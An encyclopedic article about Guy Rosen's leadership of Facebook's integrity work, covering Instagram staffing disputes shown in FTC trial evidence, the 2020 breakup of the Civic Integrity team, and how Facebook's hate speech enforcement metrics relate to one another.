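# Guy Rosen and Facebook's Central Integrity Organization

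## Rosen's rise and the building of the integrity organization, 2013 to 2019

Guy Rosen is an Israeli technology executive who in 2017 took charge of Facebook's work against harmful content, fake accounts and other abuse. The company, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, calls this work "integrity". It includes writing software to find posts that break the rules, sending doubtful cases to human reviewers and removing what they judge to be violations. Rosen became vice president of integrity and then, in 2022, chief information security officer. He announced his departure in June 2026.

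Central Integrity, the organization Rosen built, made tools and ran enforcement for more than one of the company's apps. Most of what outsiders know about its early years comes from emails and planning documents that the US government put into evidence at a trial in 2025.

### From Onavo to integrity

Rosen joined Facebook when it bought Onavo, a company he had founded with Roi Tiger, whom he had met in the Israeli military's Unit 8200. Onavo made apps that helped people spend less on mobile data, and it also sold market intelligence. The founders announced the sale on their blog in October 2013 without giving a price. Local media put it at $100 million to $200 million, according to *Facebook buys Israeli startup Onavo* (2013). Onavo became the base of Facebook's research and development centre in Israel, according to Calcalist's *Guy Rosen, Meta's CISO and top Israeli executive, announces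 departure*.

His first jobs at Facebook had little to do with abuse. A year after the sale, Ynetnews described him as product manager of Internet.org, Facebook's project to bring more of the world online. He worked from the California headquarters while Tiger ran development in Israel. A conference biography, Startupfest's *Guy Rosen*, described him as leading Internet.org while still running Onavo inside the company. The Org's *Guy Rosen* lists later posts as vice president for Internet.org and for growth, which meant getting more people to use the product. It also lists a much earlier job as lead analyst at Blue Security, an anti-spam firm, so he had some experience with abuse when he took over integrity in 2017.

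Rosen led Facebook's integrity work before his title reflected it. In March 2019, after a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, Facebook issued a statement that called him vice president of integrity. A Guardian journalist pointed out the new title, and the company changed it back to vice president of product management. The news site Heavy reported that Facebook explained neither change. Facebook later adopted the integrity title, but the date is unclear.

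It is even less clear who Rosen reported to. In his farewell message he thanked Javier Oliván, the chief operating officer, for believing in Onavo, and Naomi Gleit, the head of product, for supporting his career, but this doesn't establish that either was his manager. His emails do show that he took staffing questions directly to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive. Kevin Systrom, who co-founded Instagram and ran it until 2018, testified that every team requested a share of new hires and that Zuckerberg made all the final decisions, according to the legal news service MLex. Zuckerberg therefore controlled the size of Rosen's organization, whoever Rosen's formal manager was.

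### Why Facebook expanded the work

The trial evidence comes from a lawsuit that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition agency, filed against Facebook in 2020 over its purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. One of Facebook's defences was that its tools and know-how had helped both apps fight abuse. To rebut this, the FTC hired Damon McCoy, a computer scientist at New York University. *Expert Opinion of Prof. Damon McCoy* (McCoy, 2025) presents dozens of internal documents on slides prepared for the judge. The FTC's side chose the documents to support its case, but they are in the words of Facebook's own managers, and Rosen answered questions about several of them in court.

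Facebook expanded its integrity work mainly because it had fallen behind. The company drew heavy criticism over false news and Russian interference on its service in the 2016 US presidential election. In April 2017 Zuckerberg told Systrom that he had about 50 unassigned engineers and would put roughly 25 on integrity and about 12 each on video and groups. He cited a murder and bad activity in private groups as the pressing problems on Facebook. The scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of users, broke in March 2018, and by Systrom's account a much larger round of hiring followed.

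Rosen's plan for 2018 called for a dramatic increase in integrity engineering because the company had to "catch up everywhere", according to the *Federal Trade Commission's Post-Trial Findings of Fact* (2025), the agency's closing account of the evidence. At trial, he and Adam Mosseri, who took over Instagram in 2018, acknowledged that the company had underinvested in integrity on all its apps before 2017. Meta also conceded in the lawsuit that it had not systematically measured objectionable content on any app before the last quarter of 2017.

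### Central teams and surface teams

Facebook had shared anti-abuse tools before Rosen. Louis Brandy, an engineer who had spent years building them, told a conference in October 2014 that his team had been making its tools general enough for any new product to use, and that Instagram had been a great test of them. A larger division of labour developed after 2017.

Central teams built the classifiers, programs that estimate how likely a post is to break a given rule, and the systems that enforce the rules. Each app, or part of an app, also had its own "surface" team, which adapted the central tools to it and handled whatever the central teams had not yet taken over. Instagram's was called Well-being, and it evidently reported to Instagram's management, since Systrom and his co-founder Mike Krieger pleaded for its engineers.

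Civic Integrity, which worked on elections and political harms until Facebook broke it up in December 2020, also built classifiers, and planners counted its engineers separately from those of the central and surface teams. Business Integrity moderated advertising and stayed outside Rosen's organization until 2022. In his 2017 email, Zuckerberg already treated integrity work on advertising and on the news feed as the work of separate teams, and Instagram's planners left advertising problems out of their 2019 progress forecasts.

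The abbreviation "CI" causes real trouble here, because Facebook's staff used it for more than one thing:

- In June 2017 Systrom complained about a group that McCoy identifies as Central Integrity. When Mosseri told Rosen in May 2018 that Systrom was worried about "CI", he most likely meant the same organization, and Rosen replied as the person responsible for it.
- In October 2018 an Instagram employee wrote of handing work to "Community Integrity", a central team for the whole company, and shortened that name to "CI".
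- In the staffing request of early 2019, "CI" stands undefined next to Instagram and Civic. It could mean either, though it cannot mean Civic Integrity.

The ambiguity barely affects the argument about staffing, since on either reading the CI engineers belonged to a central team and would have served Instagram from outside it. But it makes Rosen's organization chart harder to draw, because how Community Integrity related to the rest of Central Integrity remains unclear.

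### Instagram and the limits of shared tools

Instagram ran on different back-end systems from Facebook, so it missed the efficiency that a central team ought to bring, where engineers write a hate speech classifier once and several apps use it. Gregg Stefancik, a former head of site integrity at Facebook, testified that connecting Instagram to Facebook's tools was not "plug and play". His colleague Arturo Béjar explained that engineers had to build interfaces between the systems and do new work on the models themselves.

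Engineers train a classifier on examples, using signals about each post and its author, and the finished model uses the same signals to score new posts. If Instagram lacks some of those signals, or if they mean something else there, the score is much less useful. Instagram's staff tried to run Facebook's civic classifiers directly on Instagram and reported in October 2018 that many of the signals available on Facebook did not apply. They proposed that Facebook's teams design each classifier for both apps from the first day, starting with those for drugs and child exploitation imagery.

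PhotoDNA, which compares pictures against digital fingerprints of known child abuse images, works the same way on any app and needed no retraining for Instagram. Even so, according to the FTC, Facebook took almost two years after announcing its purchase of Instagram to fully integrate the tool there.

By October 2018 Instagram was nevertheless giving up much of its own detection and enforcement. The employee who described the handover to Community Integrity reported that five policy areas were being integrated and another 20 would take at least a further year. The employee feared that Instagram, already behind, would now come second to "Blue", the company's nickname for the Facebook app. The fear was reasonable, because an app that hands its enforcement to a central team depends on that team's priorities. Four months earlier, Zuckerberg had written that integrity teams, among others, should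 probably keep Facebook as their main target "even if there are low-hanging fruit in other apps".

In the May 2018 exchange, Mosseri passed on Systrom's worry that CI had a "strong Blue bias" and added that the teams were collaborating more but the old default seemed to persist. Rosen replied, "I think this is right and it's a muscle we need to change." Bloomberg Law reported in *Instagram Suggested 'Groomers' Connect With Minors, FTC Says* (2025) that Rosen also told Mosseri that month that Instagram was "behind" on harmful content, including child exploitation and terrorism, and that he wanted to expand aggressively into these areas.

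### The staffing request of early 2019

Facebook's planners rated each type of abuse on a four-step "maturity" scale. At 0, "risk", the company was so far behind that its exposure might be growing. At 1, "basic", it had done some work but had no consistent method or measurement. At 2, "measured", staff had established a measurement and a first playbook for reducing bad experiences. At 3, "operational", they had measurably reduced those experiences and could attribute the reduction to their own work. In December 2018, by McCoy's count, Instagram was at "risk" in nine categories of content.

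Early in 2019 Instagram's managers compared their staffing with Facebook's. Instagram's surface teams had 53 engineers, roughly a sixth of the 290 on Facebook's. The managers estimated that this was half of what Instagram's size and the time people spent on it would justify. Their estimate is plausible, since doubling 53 gives a little over a third of 290, and Systrom put Instagram at about 40 percent of Facebook's size in this period. The managers then forecast that by the end of the year Facebook would get 84 percent of the way to "operational" on 23 high-priority problems, while Instagram's progress would depend on how many engineers it received.

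| Option for Instagram | New posts | Where they would go | Forecast progress by end of 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing budget | 0 | none | 42% |
| "Improved" | 67 | 33 Instagram, 34 CI | 54% |
| "Parity" | 149 | 68 Instagram, 68 CI, 13 Civic | 84% |

More than half of the positions in the larger request were for teams outside Instagram. Centralization had moved much of the cost of protecting a second app to other budgets, where Instagram's managers could request staff but not assign them.

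The forecasts are somewhat suspect, and weaker evidence than the headcounts, because managers wrote them to win staff. They also favour the bigger option. The "improved" package had 45 percent of the engineers in the "parity" package but was forecast to deliver under 30 percent of the gain.

In February 2019 Rosen wrote in an email that Instagram's integrity work was underfunded and that "this was deliberate". He had discussed it explicitly with Zuckerberg, who thought that Instagram had another year or two to catch up. "I think we are not sure that's the case anymore," Rosen wrote. Under Instagram's plan for the first half of 2019, the Well-being team, with the staff it had, would do no major proactive work on harassment, financial scams, credible threats of violence, impersonation, sexual solicitation or some forms of child exploitation.

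In June 2019 company executives received an internal study of inappropriate interactions with children on Instagram. According to the study, minors made up 7 percent of Instagram's follow recommendations to adults in general, but 27 percent of those to accounts that the company had identified as "groomers", meaning adults who behaved in a predatory way towards children. In three months Instagram had recommended nearly two million minors to such accounts, and 22 percent of those recommendations led to a follow request. The study also covered 3.7 million user reports of inappropriate comments. About a third came from minors, and 54 percent of the minors were reporting an adult.

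Product decisions contributed to these problems, along with the shortage of integrity engineers. The recommendation system was designed to increase use of the app, and the default privacy settings for minors did not limit who could comment on their posts. For comments, the study attributed part of the problem to staffing, since the company had allocated no resources to preventing such contact there. Meta responded in 2025 that these were old documents taken out of context. It said that it had started work in 2018 on limiting the recommendations shown to suspicious adults, and it pointed to technology from 2021 that keeps such adults from finding teenagers' accounts.

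### Rosen's testimony and the ruling

Systrom testified in April 2025 that Zuckerberg had starved Instagram of resources, partly because Zuckerberg saw its success as a threat to Facebook. Rosen took the stand on May 6 and testified that it would not be fair to say the company had starved Instagram's integrity team. He said that Zuckerberg had agreed with him on the need to support Instagram. Rosen also said he believed nobody else in the industry had invested as much in integrity problems or given them such priority.

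The FTC's lawyer, Susan Musser, asked Rosen about the $15 billion Facebook spent buying back its own shares in 2017 and 2018. He replied that the company had spent about $30 billion on integrity over a decade, and that some 40,000 people now worked on safety and security. "I think we grew almost as fast as we could throughout these years," he said, as Chris May reported in *Facebook boosted stock price, underfunded Instagram integrity, US FTC says at trial* (2025).

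The evidence supports some of this. Instagram's Well-being team had 29 engineers in May 2018, and the surface team numbered 53 by early 2019, so the team nearly doubled in under a year unless the two counts cover different groups. Facebook's own app was also short of staff. Its "cross-check" programme gave posts by prominent users an extra human review before removal, but in 2019 it had too few specialist reviewers to prevent delays, and offending posts stayed up in the meantime. A company can outspend its whole industry while underfunding one of its apps, so Rosen's comparison with competitors does not contradict the Instagram documents.

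His remark about growing as fast as possible is harder to accept. It may be true of integrity as a whole, but for Instagram it conflicts with his February 2019 email, which described the limit as Zuckerberg's decision rather than a difficulty in hiring. The large totals also give the remark little support. The FTC objected that Meta had produced no document from the time to support them, that "safety and security" is a wider category than integrity, and that nobody had broken the totals down by app.

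McCoy conceded under cross-examination that integrity work has no industry standard and that he had never claimed Meta fell short of best practice. When he argued that Meta's techniques were nothing special, Judge James Boasberg pointed to an email on McCoy's own slides in which an Instagram employee called Facebook an industry leader on PhotoDNA. Boasberg told McCoy that the email seemed to contradict him.

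The documents show that Instagram had fewer engineers than its own managers thought it needed, and that this was a choice, but they cannot show how much more harmful material people saw as a result. Meta's main measure, prevalence, might have answered that question. It is the estimated share of all content views that are views of rule-breaking content, and Meta kept no such figures for Instagram until 2021.

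Boasberg never settled the dispute. During the testimony he called integrity "an ancillary point to begin with" and asked both sides to speed up. On November 18, 2025, he ruled for Meta, finding that it competes with TikTok and YouTube and holds no monopoly in that wider market. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) has no section on integrity and limits the decision to the product market and monopoly power. Boasberg found that Facebook and Instagram had improved over the years, but he based that finding on new features, research spending and better advertising. *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Meta Victory in FTC Case Challenging Instagram and WhatsApp Acquisitions*, published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, notes that he did not decide whether the acquisitions were unlawful. The ruling therefore does not establish that Rosen was right about Instagram.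 The FTC has appealed, and in October 2026 it was still asking the appeals court to reinstate the case, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026).

### WhatsApp

WhatsApp was barely part of the central system, whereas Instagram was partly integrated into it. Facebook bought the messaging app in 2014 and connected it to some of its spam-fighting tools in late 2015 and early 2016. WhatsApp still had no formal integrity team in January 2018. It had one by May 2019, when an internal review said that the team was responsible for every problem on the app and that WhatsApp was the least centralized of all the surfaces.

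One likely reason is that WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them, which prevents a classifier on the company's servers from scoring the text. The company can still use signals such as user reports and how fast a new account sends messages, both of which WhatsApp's founders had used against spammers before the sale. Meta has no prevalence figures for WhatsApp, only yearly counts of banned accounts that begin in 2020. In November 2020, more than three years after he took over integrity, Rosen wrote, "Right now my team doesn't do much on WA."

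## The December 2020 reorganization of Civic Integrity

In early December 2020, a month after the US presidential election, Facebook broke up Civic Integrity and moved its staff into the organization Rosen ran. Rosen denies that Facebook disbanded the team. Frances Haugen, a product manager on the team, says the reorganization convinced her that she needed help from outside the company. Before she left in May 2021, she copied tens of thousands of pages of internal research, which she gave to Congress, regulators and the press.

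### What the team did

Samidh Chakrabarti led Civic Integrity. Facebook's *Q&A on Upcoming US and Brazil Elections* (2018) introduced him to reporters as director of its elections and civic engagement work. According to an internal document from February 2020, the team's mission was to "strengthen societies by ensuring our platforms are safe and trusted for civic engagement". Haugen went through that document and others with investigators in the House January 6 Committee's *Continued Interview of Frances Haugen* (2021).

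By late 2020 Civic Integrity had roughly 300 people working on voter suppression, foreign influence campaigns and false claims about elections. Its linguists helped classify posts in the languages of the countries it covered. According to The Information, a technology news site that saw the reorganization memos, the team's staff had also been central to disputed decisions about posts by politicians such as Donald Trump and about Facebook's influence in politically fragile countries such as Myanmar.

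Civic Integrity did not make the final decisions on such matters. According to the internal Facebook memo *Political Influences on Content Policy*, the communications and public policy teams routinely gave input on enforcement, new rules and the design of algorithms, and often blocked changes that could harm powerful political figures. The memo describes this as a common complaint inside the integrity organization, so it was not limited to Chakrabarti's team.

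The team had already reorganized once that year. In February, just after the Iowa caucuses, it regrouped into three "pillars" for ecosystems, problems and crises. Haugen thought the main aim was to put more people on rapid response. The crisis pillar built software for IPOCs, the temporary war rooms that Facebook opened for elections and emergencies. The ecosystem pillar included three groups that made tools for everyone else. One built software to detect accounts and groups acting together, another collected outside data such as lists of politicians, and the third was building common infrastructure for classifiers, including those for hate speech and voter suppression. Because hate speech was not only an election problem, Civic Integrity's work already overlapped with that of Rosen's central teams.

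### Loyalty and friction

Members of the team took an informal oath to "serve the people's interest first, not Facebook's". Five former employees described it to TIME for an October 2021 cover story, which the blog American Power (2021) reproduces at length. Former employees also said that Chakrabarti often invoked the oath. When TIME asked whether Facebook's executives held the same values, a spokesperson replied that everyone at the company was committed to understanding its impact, keeping people safe and reducing polarization. These are the other parts of the oath, but the spokesperson did not mention putting the people's interest before Facebook's.

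In the autumn of 2019, the team also delivered an unwelcome assessment of how ready Facebook was for foreseeable problems in the coming election. The results were so bad that the team's chart needed two shades of red. Jeff Horwitz, a Wall Street Journal reporter, gave this account to Hendrix (2023) in *Broken Code*, an interview about Horwitz's book on Facebook, which has the same title. Horwitz said that civic work had stalled for much of 2019, and he credited Rosen with supporting a hurried effort to catch up in the summer and autumn of 2020.

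Brian Fishman, who ran Facebook's policy on terrorist and hate groups, had heard complaints about the Civic Integrity team. He said in the House January 6 Committee's *Interview of Brian Fishman* (2022) that the team wanted to go further than others in changing the recommendation systems and did not always involve the teams it affected. It had its own engineers and could build things without asking anyone, so it had little incentive to collaborate. Fishman warned that this was hearsay, since he had worked little with Civic Integrity, and he would not attribute any complaint to a particular person. But he had no strong view on whether the reorganization was a good idea, which makes him a fairly good witness to the friction, though not to who caused it.

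The team was also less independent of Facebook's commercial interests than the oath might suggest. In 2020 staff found that when Facebook removed a violent group, the same administrators could start another under the same name with a clean record. The finding was raised at Civic Integrity's own weekly review meeting. Haugen attended, and by her account aggressive action was ruled out there because it would slightly slow the growth of groups. She thought Facebook might have addressed the problem later.

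### The memos and the new structure

The memos went out on December 2, 2020. The Information, citing the memos and two current employees, reported that the roughly 300 people in Civic Integrity would join teams in Rosen's Central Integrity organization in a reorganization beginning that week. Chakrabarti was taking a leave and would probably look for a new role when he returned.

In CBS News' *Whistleblower*, the television interview in which she revealed her identity, Haugen recalled managers saying more bluntly, "We're dissolving Civic Integrity." She added that the company "basically said" it had got through the election without riots and could now do without the team. This second remark is her characterization of the company's reasoning, not the text of a memo.

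Chakrabarti had left Facebook by December 2021, when Haugen spoke of his time there as past. It is less clear where each of his team's functions went. Haugen told the House January 6 Committee that the vast majority of the staff ended up under an organization known internally as CIPCO, which covered most integrity work. She thought, but was not sure, that the first two letters stood for Community Integrity, the name of the company-wide team that had begun taking over Instagram's enforcement in 2018. If she was right, Community Integrity was by then probably either part of Central Integrity or another name for much of it, since the same people were in Central Integrity according to the memos.

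In *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen and WSJ Reporter Jeff Horwitz Reflect* (Hendrix, 2022), Haugen, who was among those moved, recalled getting a new boss and spending months re-establishing her credibility in an unfamiliar part of the company. She worked on threat intelligence and counter-espionage during that period. CIPCO's operations staff, many of them contractors, worked on a range of problems, and product teams had to request the staff's hours in advance. Haugen had never been through that process, but she supposed that if Rosen wanted something funded, the company would find the money.

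Three weeks after the memos, Facebook answered written questions from senators who had heard Zuckerberg testify in November. Senator Patrick Leahy had asked about the scope of the company's promised post-mortem on election misinformation. Facebook (2020) replied that it was evaluating all its election-related measures to decide whether any should stay, and it described a study by outside academics. The reply did not mention that the company had just broken up its main election team. In answer to another question, Facebook wrote that many teams had worked on Myanmar over the years and that it had built one dedicated to the country. That description is general enough to fit the company both before and after the reorganization.

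### The case for the merger

Rosen defended the change in a statement to TIME in October 2021. "We did not disband Civic Integrity," he said. He said the team had been integrated into a larger one so that "the incredible work pioneered for elections could be applied even further", and gave health as an example. He added, "Their work continues to this day." The company made the same argument to VICE News, saying it had put the work into a "more cohesive, larger organization" to expand it.

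Haugen's work is some of the best evidence for this. In October 2019 Facebook found a Russian operation that was sending tailored falsehoods to narrow audiences, including police officers and African American activists. To detect such campaigns, staff needed a way to divide the population into groups without labeling people. Haugen helped design a system that identified communities from the groups and pages people joined and used, and gave each community a number instead of a name. Analysts could then see which communities were receiving or spreading a given kind of post. A colleague later found that groups associated with two of these communities had produced most of the voter suppression posts in US groups over two months, and that the method looked promising for hate speech as well. Haugen told the committee she felt vindicated, because she had argued from the start that the system would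 work for other harms.

Reducing duplication is also a reasonable argument for the reorganization, though Rosen did not make it in his statement. Civic Integrity and the central teams both worked on classifiers, and the complaints Fishman heard were about a team that worked too much on its own. In a December 11 planning document, CIPCO's teams were asked to make investments that Haugen remembered as being about developing AI more efficiently and sharing more systems.

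But this shows only that other teams could use Civic Integrity's methods. Engineers elsewhere could have adopted the segmentation system while the unit stayed intact. The company's accounts are also not quite consistent. According to CBS News, Facebook said the work had gone to "other units", which sounds more like dispersal than a larger and more cohesive team. Rosen was right that the staff kept their jobs and that much of the work went on, but "disband" is a fair word for ending a unit that had its own head, mission and engineers.

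### The case against it

Haugen told a Senate subcommittee in October 2021 that the dissolution "really felt like a betrayal". She said staff had given up a lot to protect the election and Facebook had broken its promises to them. She later argued that large organizations resist change, so leaders who want it have to pick out a vanguard and visibly protect it. Civic Integrity had been that vanguard. On this view, keeping the same 300 people at Facebook mattered little, because their colleagues had seen the protection end.

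Former employees also questioned the motive, saying that management had grown tired of the team's criticisms, according to a press account quoted by Nieman Lab. Haugen had heard in a meeting that Civic Integrity's money came from the company's antitrust budget, on the theory that a disastrous election might lead the government to break Facebook up. This would explain why support faded after the election, but she had no document to support the claim.

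The most serious allegation concerns Rosen directly. Horwitz told Hendrix that as soon as news organizations called the election, Zuckerberg ordered staff not to shut down or even study groups that were attacking its legitimacy. Chakrabarti then wrote in a memo to the human resources department that Rosen had told him the company would come under pressure to act if it kept watching such material, and that it wanted to avoid this pressure.

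This is only Chakrabarti's account of the conversation, relayed by a journalist, and he had an obvious grievance if he wrote it after losing his team. Still, it is specific, and he addressed it to a department that could have checked it with Rosen. If it is accurate, Rosen left out an important fact when he talked of carrying the election work further, which is that he had discouraged part of that work only weeks before.

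Zuckerberg's order also complicates the critics' case. He had told Civic Integrity to stop monitoring the campaign against the election result before the memos, while the team still existed, so keeping it together would not by itself have restored the monitoring.

### After the breakup: January 2021

Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol on January 6, five weeks after the memos. A former member of the team told TIME that Facebook "did take its eye off the ball in dissolving the team", and that the remaining teams had much less power to change anything. Haugen told House investigators that the new organization had scheduled performance reviews for January 4 to 8, and that staff often shut out other work during reviews. Asked who should have pulled people off their reviews to prepare, she said she wasn't sure who had held that responsibility once Chakrabarti was gone, but guessed it was Rosen.

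Haugen made clear that much of this is conjecture, and other documents she discussed are evidence against it. In January 2021 Facebook was running several war rooms at once, named after the Georgia runoff elections, the inauguration and the storming of the Capitol. She said this was an unusual number to run at one time. She first thought it odd that the agenda for a war room training session was dated January 12, but further down she noticed daily meetings scheduled from January 4. Fortune (2021) also reported that the election war room stayed open until after the inauguration. Rosen (2021) wrote in *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day* that experts from across Facebook staffed it.

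The emergency system therefore lasted longer than the team that had built its software, and so did some of the monitoring. A roadmap that Haugen had filed with the December 11 document described a rise in calls for civil war, especially in the United States and Ethiopia, and included planned work on a policy to address them. By the spring she was in a working group on networks of real people who coordinate to cause harm. The groups disputing the election had exposed a gap in Facebook's rules on such networks.

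In early January, the company seems to have lacked a senior person whose main job was addressing political harm and who had the engineers to act on it. It is very hard to know whether such a person could have made much difference in five weeks, under a chief executive who did not want the subject studied.

### Departures and later headcounts

"A lot of people left the company," the former team member told TIME, without giving a number. They may not all have left in protest. The account quoted by Nieman Lab describes election staff who were exhausted after months of work and took leave or moved to other jobs. Haugen left partly because she had moved to Puerto Rico and Facebook would not let her work from there. People Matters' *Facebook chief of advertising integrity resigns* reports that Rob Leathern, the head of advertising integrity, left on December 30, but he had worked in Business Integrity,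 not Civic Integrity.

The best-known evidence of decline is a New York Times report from June 2022, whose opening appears in Editor & Publisher's *As midterms loom, elections are no longer top priority for Meta CEO*. It said that the 2020 election team had more than 300 people, and that by then about 60 people focused primarily on elections. The Associated Press shortened this to a cut "from 300 to 60". *What's worse than an insurrection?*, a memo by the campaign group Accountable Tech, called it an 80 percent reduction.

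These figures do not measure the same thing, and neither does the company's own.

| Figure | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly 300 people | December 2020 | Employees of Civic Integrity |
| More than 300 people | 2020 | An election team drawn from across the company |
| Roughly 60 people | June 2022 | Those focused primarily on elections, leaving out others who split their time |
| More than 40 teams | 2020 election | Teams that took part in preparations, by Facebook's count |

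The first two numbers are similar and the groups surely overlapped, but Civic Integrity also worked on problems outside elections, and the election team included people from outside Civic Integrity. The third number, from 2022, is based on a stricter test than either, because it counts only people who worked primarily on elections. A fair comparison would need the number who worked primarily on elections in 2020, or the number who worked on them at all in 2022. The company prefers to count teams, as its spokeswoman Lena Pietsch did in CBS News' *Facebook's response to 60 Minutes' report*, but this is no better, because a team counts the same whether two or fifty of its people worked on the election.

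The election staff probably did shrink somewhat. The Times also reported that Facebook had dispersed the core election team. Four employees told the paper that Zuckerberg no longer met weekly with the people working on election security, who now met with Nick Clegg, the president of global affairs. They said Zuckerberg's attention had shifted to the metaverse, the virtual world he hoped to build. That shift could have reduced the election staff even without the December 2020 reorganization, so even an accurate headcount would not show how much of the decline the reorganization caused.

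In August 2022, Chakrabarti publicly objected that Meta's plan for the midterms did not mention temporary changes to how it ranked posts. He called the omission "a big step backwards from 2020" and thought it mattered much more than any particular content rule.

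## Rosen's public defence of the enforcement record, 2020 to 2021

Rosen also had to defend Facebook's record in public. When newspapers or politicians attacked it, he often replied in a signed post on the company's website, usually with a lot of figures. Two of the most important posts, one about hate speech and one about the 2020 election, came in October 2021, while news organizations were publishing the documents Haugen had copied.

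### The Wall Street Journal's report on hate speech

The first post responded to a Wall Street Journal report on how little hate speech Facebook's software removed. Executives had long said that artificial intelligence would clean up the service. Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*, which reproduces the opening of the report, quotes a much more pessimistic internal note from mid-2019. In it, a senior engineer and research scientist estimated that automated systems removed posts that generated 2 percent of the views of rule-breaking hate speech. He thought it would be very difficult to exceed 10 to 20 percent in the short to medium term without a major change in strategy. In March 2021 another team put the figure at 3 to 5 percent for hate speech and 0.6 percent for content that broke the rules on violence and incitement.

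An internal memo quoted in Kissane's *Meta in Myanmar, Part III* helps explain why the numbers were so low. It describes Facebook's usual method, which was to pay people to label about 100,000 posts as hateful or not, train a classifier on them, and let it delete posts automatically "at 95% precision". This means the company accepted that about one deletion in 20 would be wrong. To meet that standard, a classifier must leave up every post it is less sure about. According to the memo, this approach was "just never going to make much of a dent". Techdirt's *Facebook AI Moderation Continues To Suck Because Moderation At Scale Is Impossible* reports that insiders also told the Journal that Facebook's leaders worried more about taking down too many posts, so engineers tended to train models that avoided false positives.

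### Rosen's reply

In *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, Rosen denied that Facebook's technology for fighting hate speech was inadequate or that the company had deliberately misrepresented its progress. He wrote that the prevalence of hate speech had fallen by almost half in three quarters, to about five in every 10,000 content views. He considered prevalence the most important measure because it shows how much hate speech people see.

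Rosen argued that removal was only one of Facebook's tools. When its software detected possible hate speech but could not confirm it, the company could show the post to fewer people, flag it for review, or stop recommending groups and pages that regularly posted such material. He said that a lower bar for deletion would harm people who were condemning hate speech or describing their own experience of it.

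Rosen also complained that critics were misconstruing the proactive detection rate. It had risen from 23.6 percent, when Facebook first reported on hate speech, to over 97 percent. He conceded that this rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing".

He did not say whether the internal estimates were right. A company spokesman, Andy Stone, said the estimates covered only posts removed by AI and left out other steps, such as ranking posts lower, according to ETCentric's *Facebook Said to Inflate AI Takedown Rates for Hate Speech* (2021).

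### How all the figures can be true

Each figure is a share of a different total. The proactive detection rate is the share of the content Facebook acted on that it found before a user reported it. The removal rate is the share of all rule-breaking content, including content Facebook never found, that the company removed. Prevalence is the share of all content views that were of rule-breaking content, and most views are of harmless posts.

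The internal removal estimates could count posts or views, but views are more likely. The Journal's reporters worked from the documents themselves and specifically described both estimates, the 2 percent and the 3 to 5 percent, as shares of views, which give a widely seen post more weight than an obscure one. The memo excerpts in Kissane's essay sound more like a count of posts, since one refers to "all of the hate speech posted to Facebook", but their wording may be looser.

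Suppose people view content on Facebook ten million times, and 5,000 of these views are of hate speech, spread over 1,000 posts. Facebook removes 40 of the posts, and its software found 39 of those 40 before any user reported them. The 40 posts had been viewed 200 times before Facebook removed them.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive detection rate | 39 of 40 removed posts | 97.5% |
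| Removal rate, counting posts | 40 of 1,000 posts | 4% |
| Removal rate, counting views | 200 of 5,000 views | 4% |
| Prevalence | 5,000 of 10,000,000 views | 0.05% |

The two removal rates match here only because the removed posts drew an average number of views. If they had drawn 1,000 views, the rate would be 20 percent by views but still 4 percent by posts. A rate based on views can also understate how well the software works, since a post it deletes before anyone sees it has no views to count unless staff estimate how many it would have had.

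So the Journal's figures and Rosen's did not refute each other. In *Cross-checking Facebook*, a critique from the advocacy group Ranking Digital Rights, Rochefort and Rogoff (2021) called Facebook's public and internal statements "not technically contradictory" but typical of a company that obscured its record. Facebook's quarterly reports gave the proactive rate and, from November 2020, the prevalence of hate speech, but not the removal rate.

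People did misread the proactive rate, as Rosen said. Kissane quotes Fast Company, which wrote in 2020 that Facebook was removing 95 percent of hate content before anyone saw it. But Zuckerberg had made much the same mistake in April 2018, when he told a House committee that Facebook's systems could identify and take down 99 percent of the al-Qaeda and ISIS content on the service. The day before, he had correctly described the figure to senators as 99 percent of the content Facebook took down.

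The proactive rate also rises when Facebook acts on fewer user complaints, a worse defect that Rosen's post did not address. According to the Journal, Facebook had cut the time reviewers spent on users' hate speech complaints in about 2019 and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints. This made the software look more successful than it was. If complaints had led to 31 removals in the example instead of one, the proactive rate would have been 39 out of 70, or 56 percent. If Facebook then ignored complaints until only one led to a removal, the rate would rise to 97.5 percent, even though the software had found nothing more and 30 more hateful posts stayed online.

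Much of the improvement was probably still real. The number of hate speech posts Facebook acted on rose from 9.5 million in the first quarter of 2020 to 22.5 million in the second, according to the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American group that campaigns against antisemitism and other hatred. Neglecting complaints would have lowered that number.

### What prevalence captures and what it hides

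Facebook cannot check every view, so it samples them and has reviewers label the content. At least two people label each item, and a third decides if they disagree. Facebook's first estimate for hate speech, covering July to September 2020, was 0.10 to 0.11 percent of views, according to its *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* (2020).

Prevalence reflects both removal and demotion, the practice of showing a post to fewer people. Suppose Facebook demoted the hate speech it left up in the example until all 1,000 posts together drew 2,500 views instead of 5,000, and harmless posts made up the difference. Prevalence would halve to 0.025 percent, while the removal rate by posts would stay at 4 percent. Rosen was right that a removal rate does not count demotion. Demotion is a milder sanction than removal, though, and the Journal noted that the accounts behind demoted posts went unpunished.

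The next two quarterly figures were lower still. Rosen (2021), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Third Quarter 2021*, put prevalence at 0.03 percent for July to September 2021 and credited better technology and changes to the news feed's ranking, including "improved personalization". For the last quarter of 2021 the company reported 0.02 to 0.03 percent. It acted on 17.4 million pieces of hate speech in that quarter, down from 22.1 million in the third quarter of 2020, and the proactive rate slipped to 95.9 percent. More removals therefore cannot explain the fall, but faster removal, heavier demotion or a drop in the amount of hate speech posted might.

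ADL responded to the first figures by calculating that even such a small percentage meant Facebook's 1.82 billion daily users could see hate speech up to 10 billion times a week, or 520 billion times a year. These totals count a post again each time someone sees it. The weekly figure works out at five or six views of hate speech per daily user. It implies that each user looks at roughly 700 items a day, which is a generous assumption, but a quarter of the total would still be 2.5 billion views a week.

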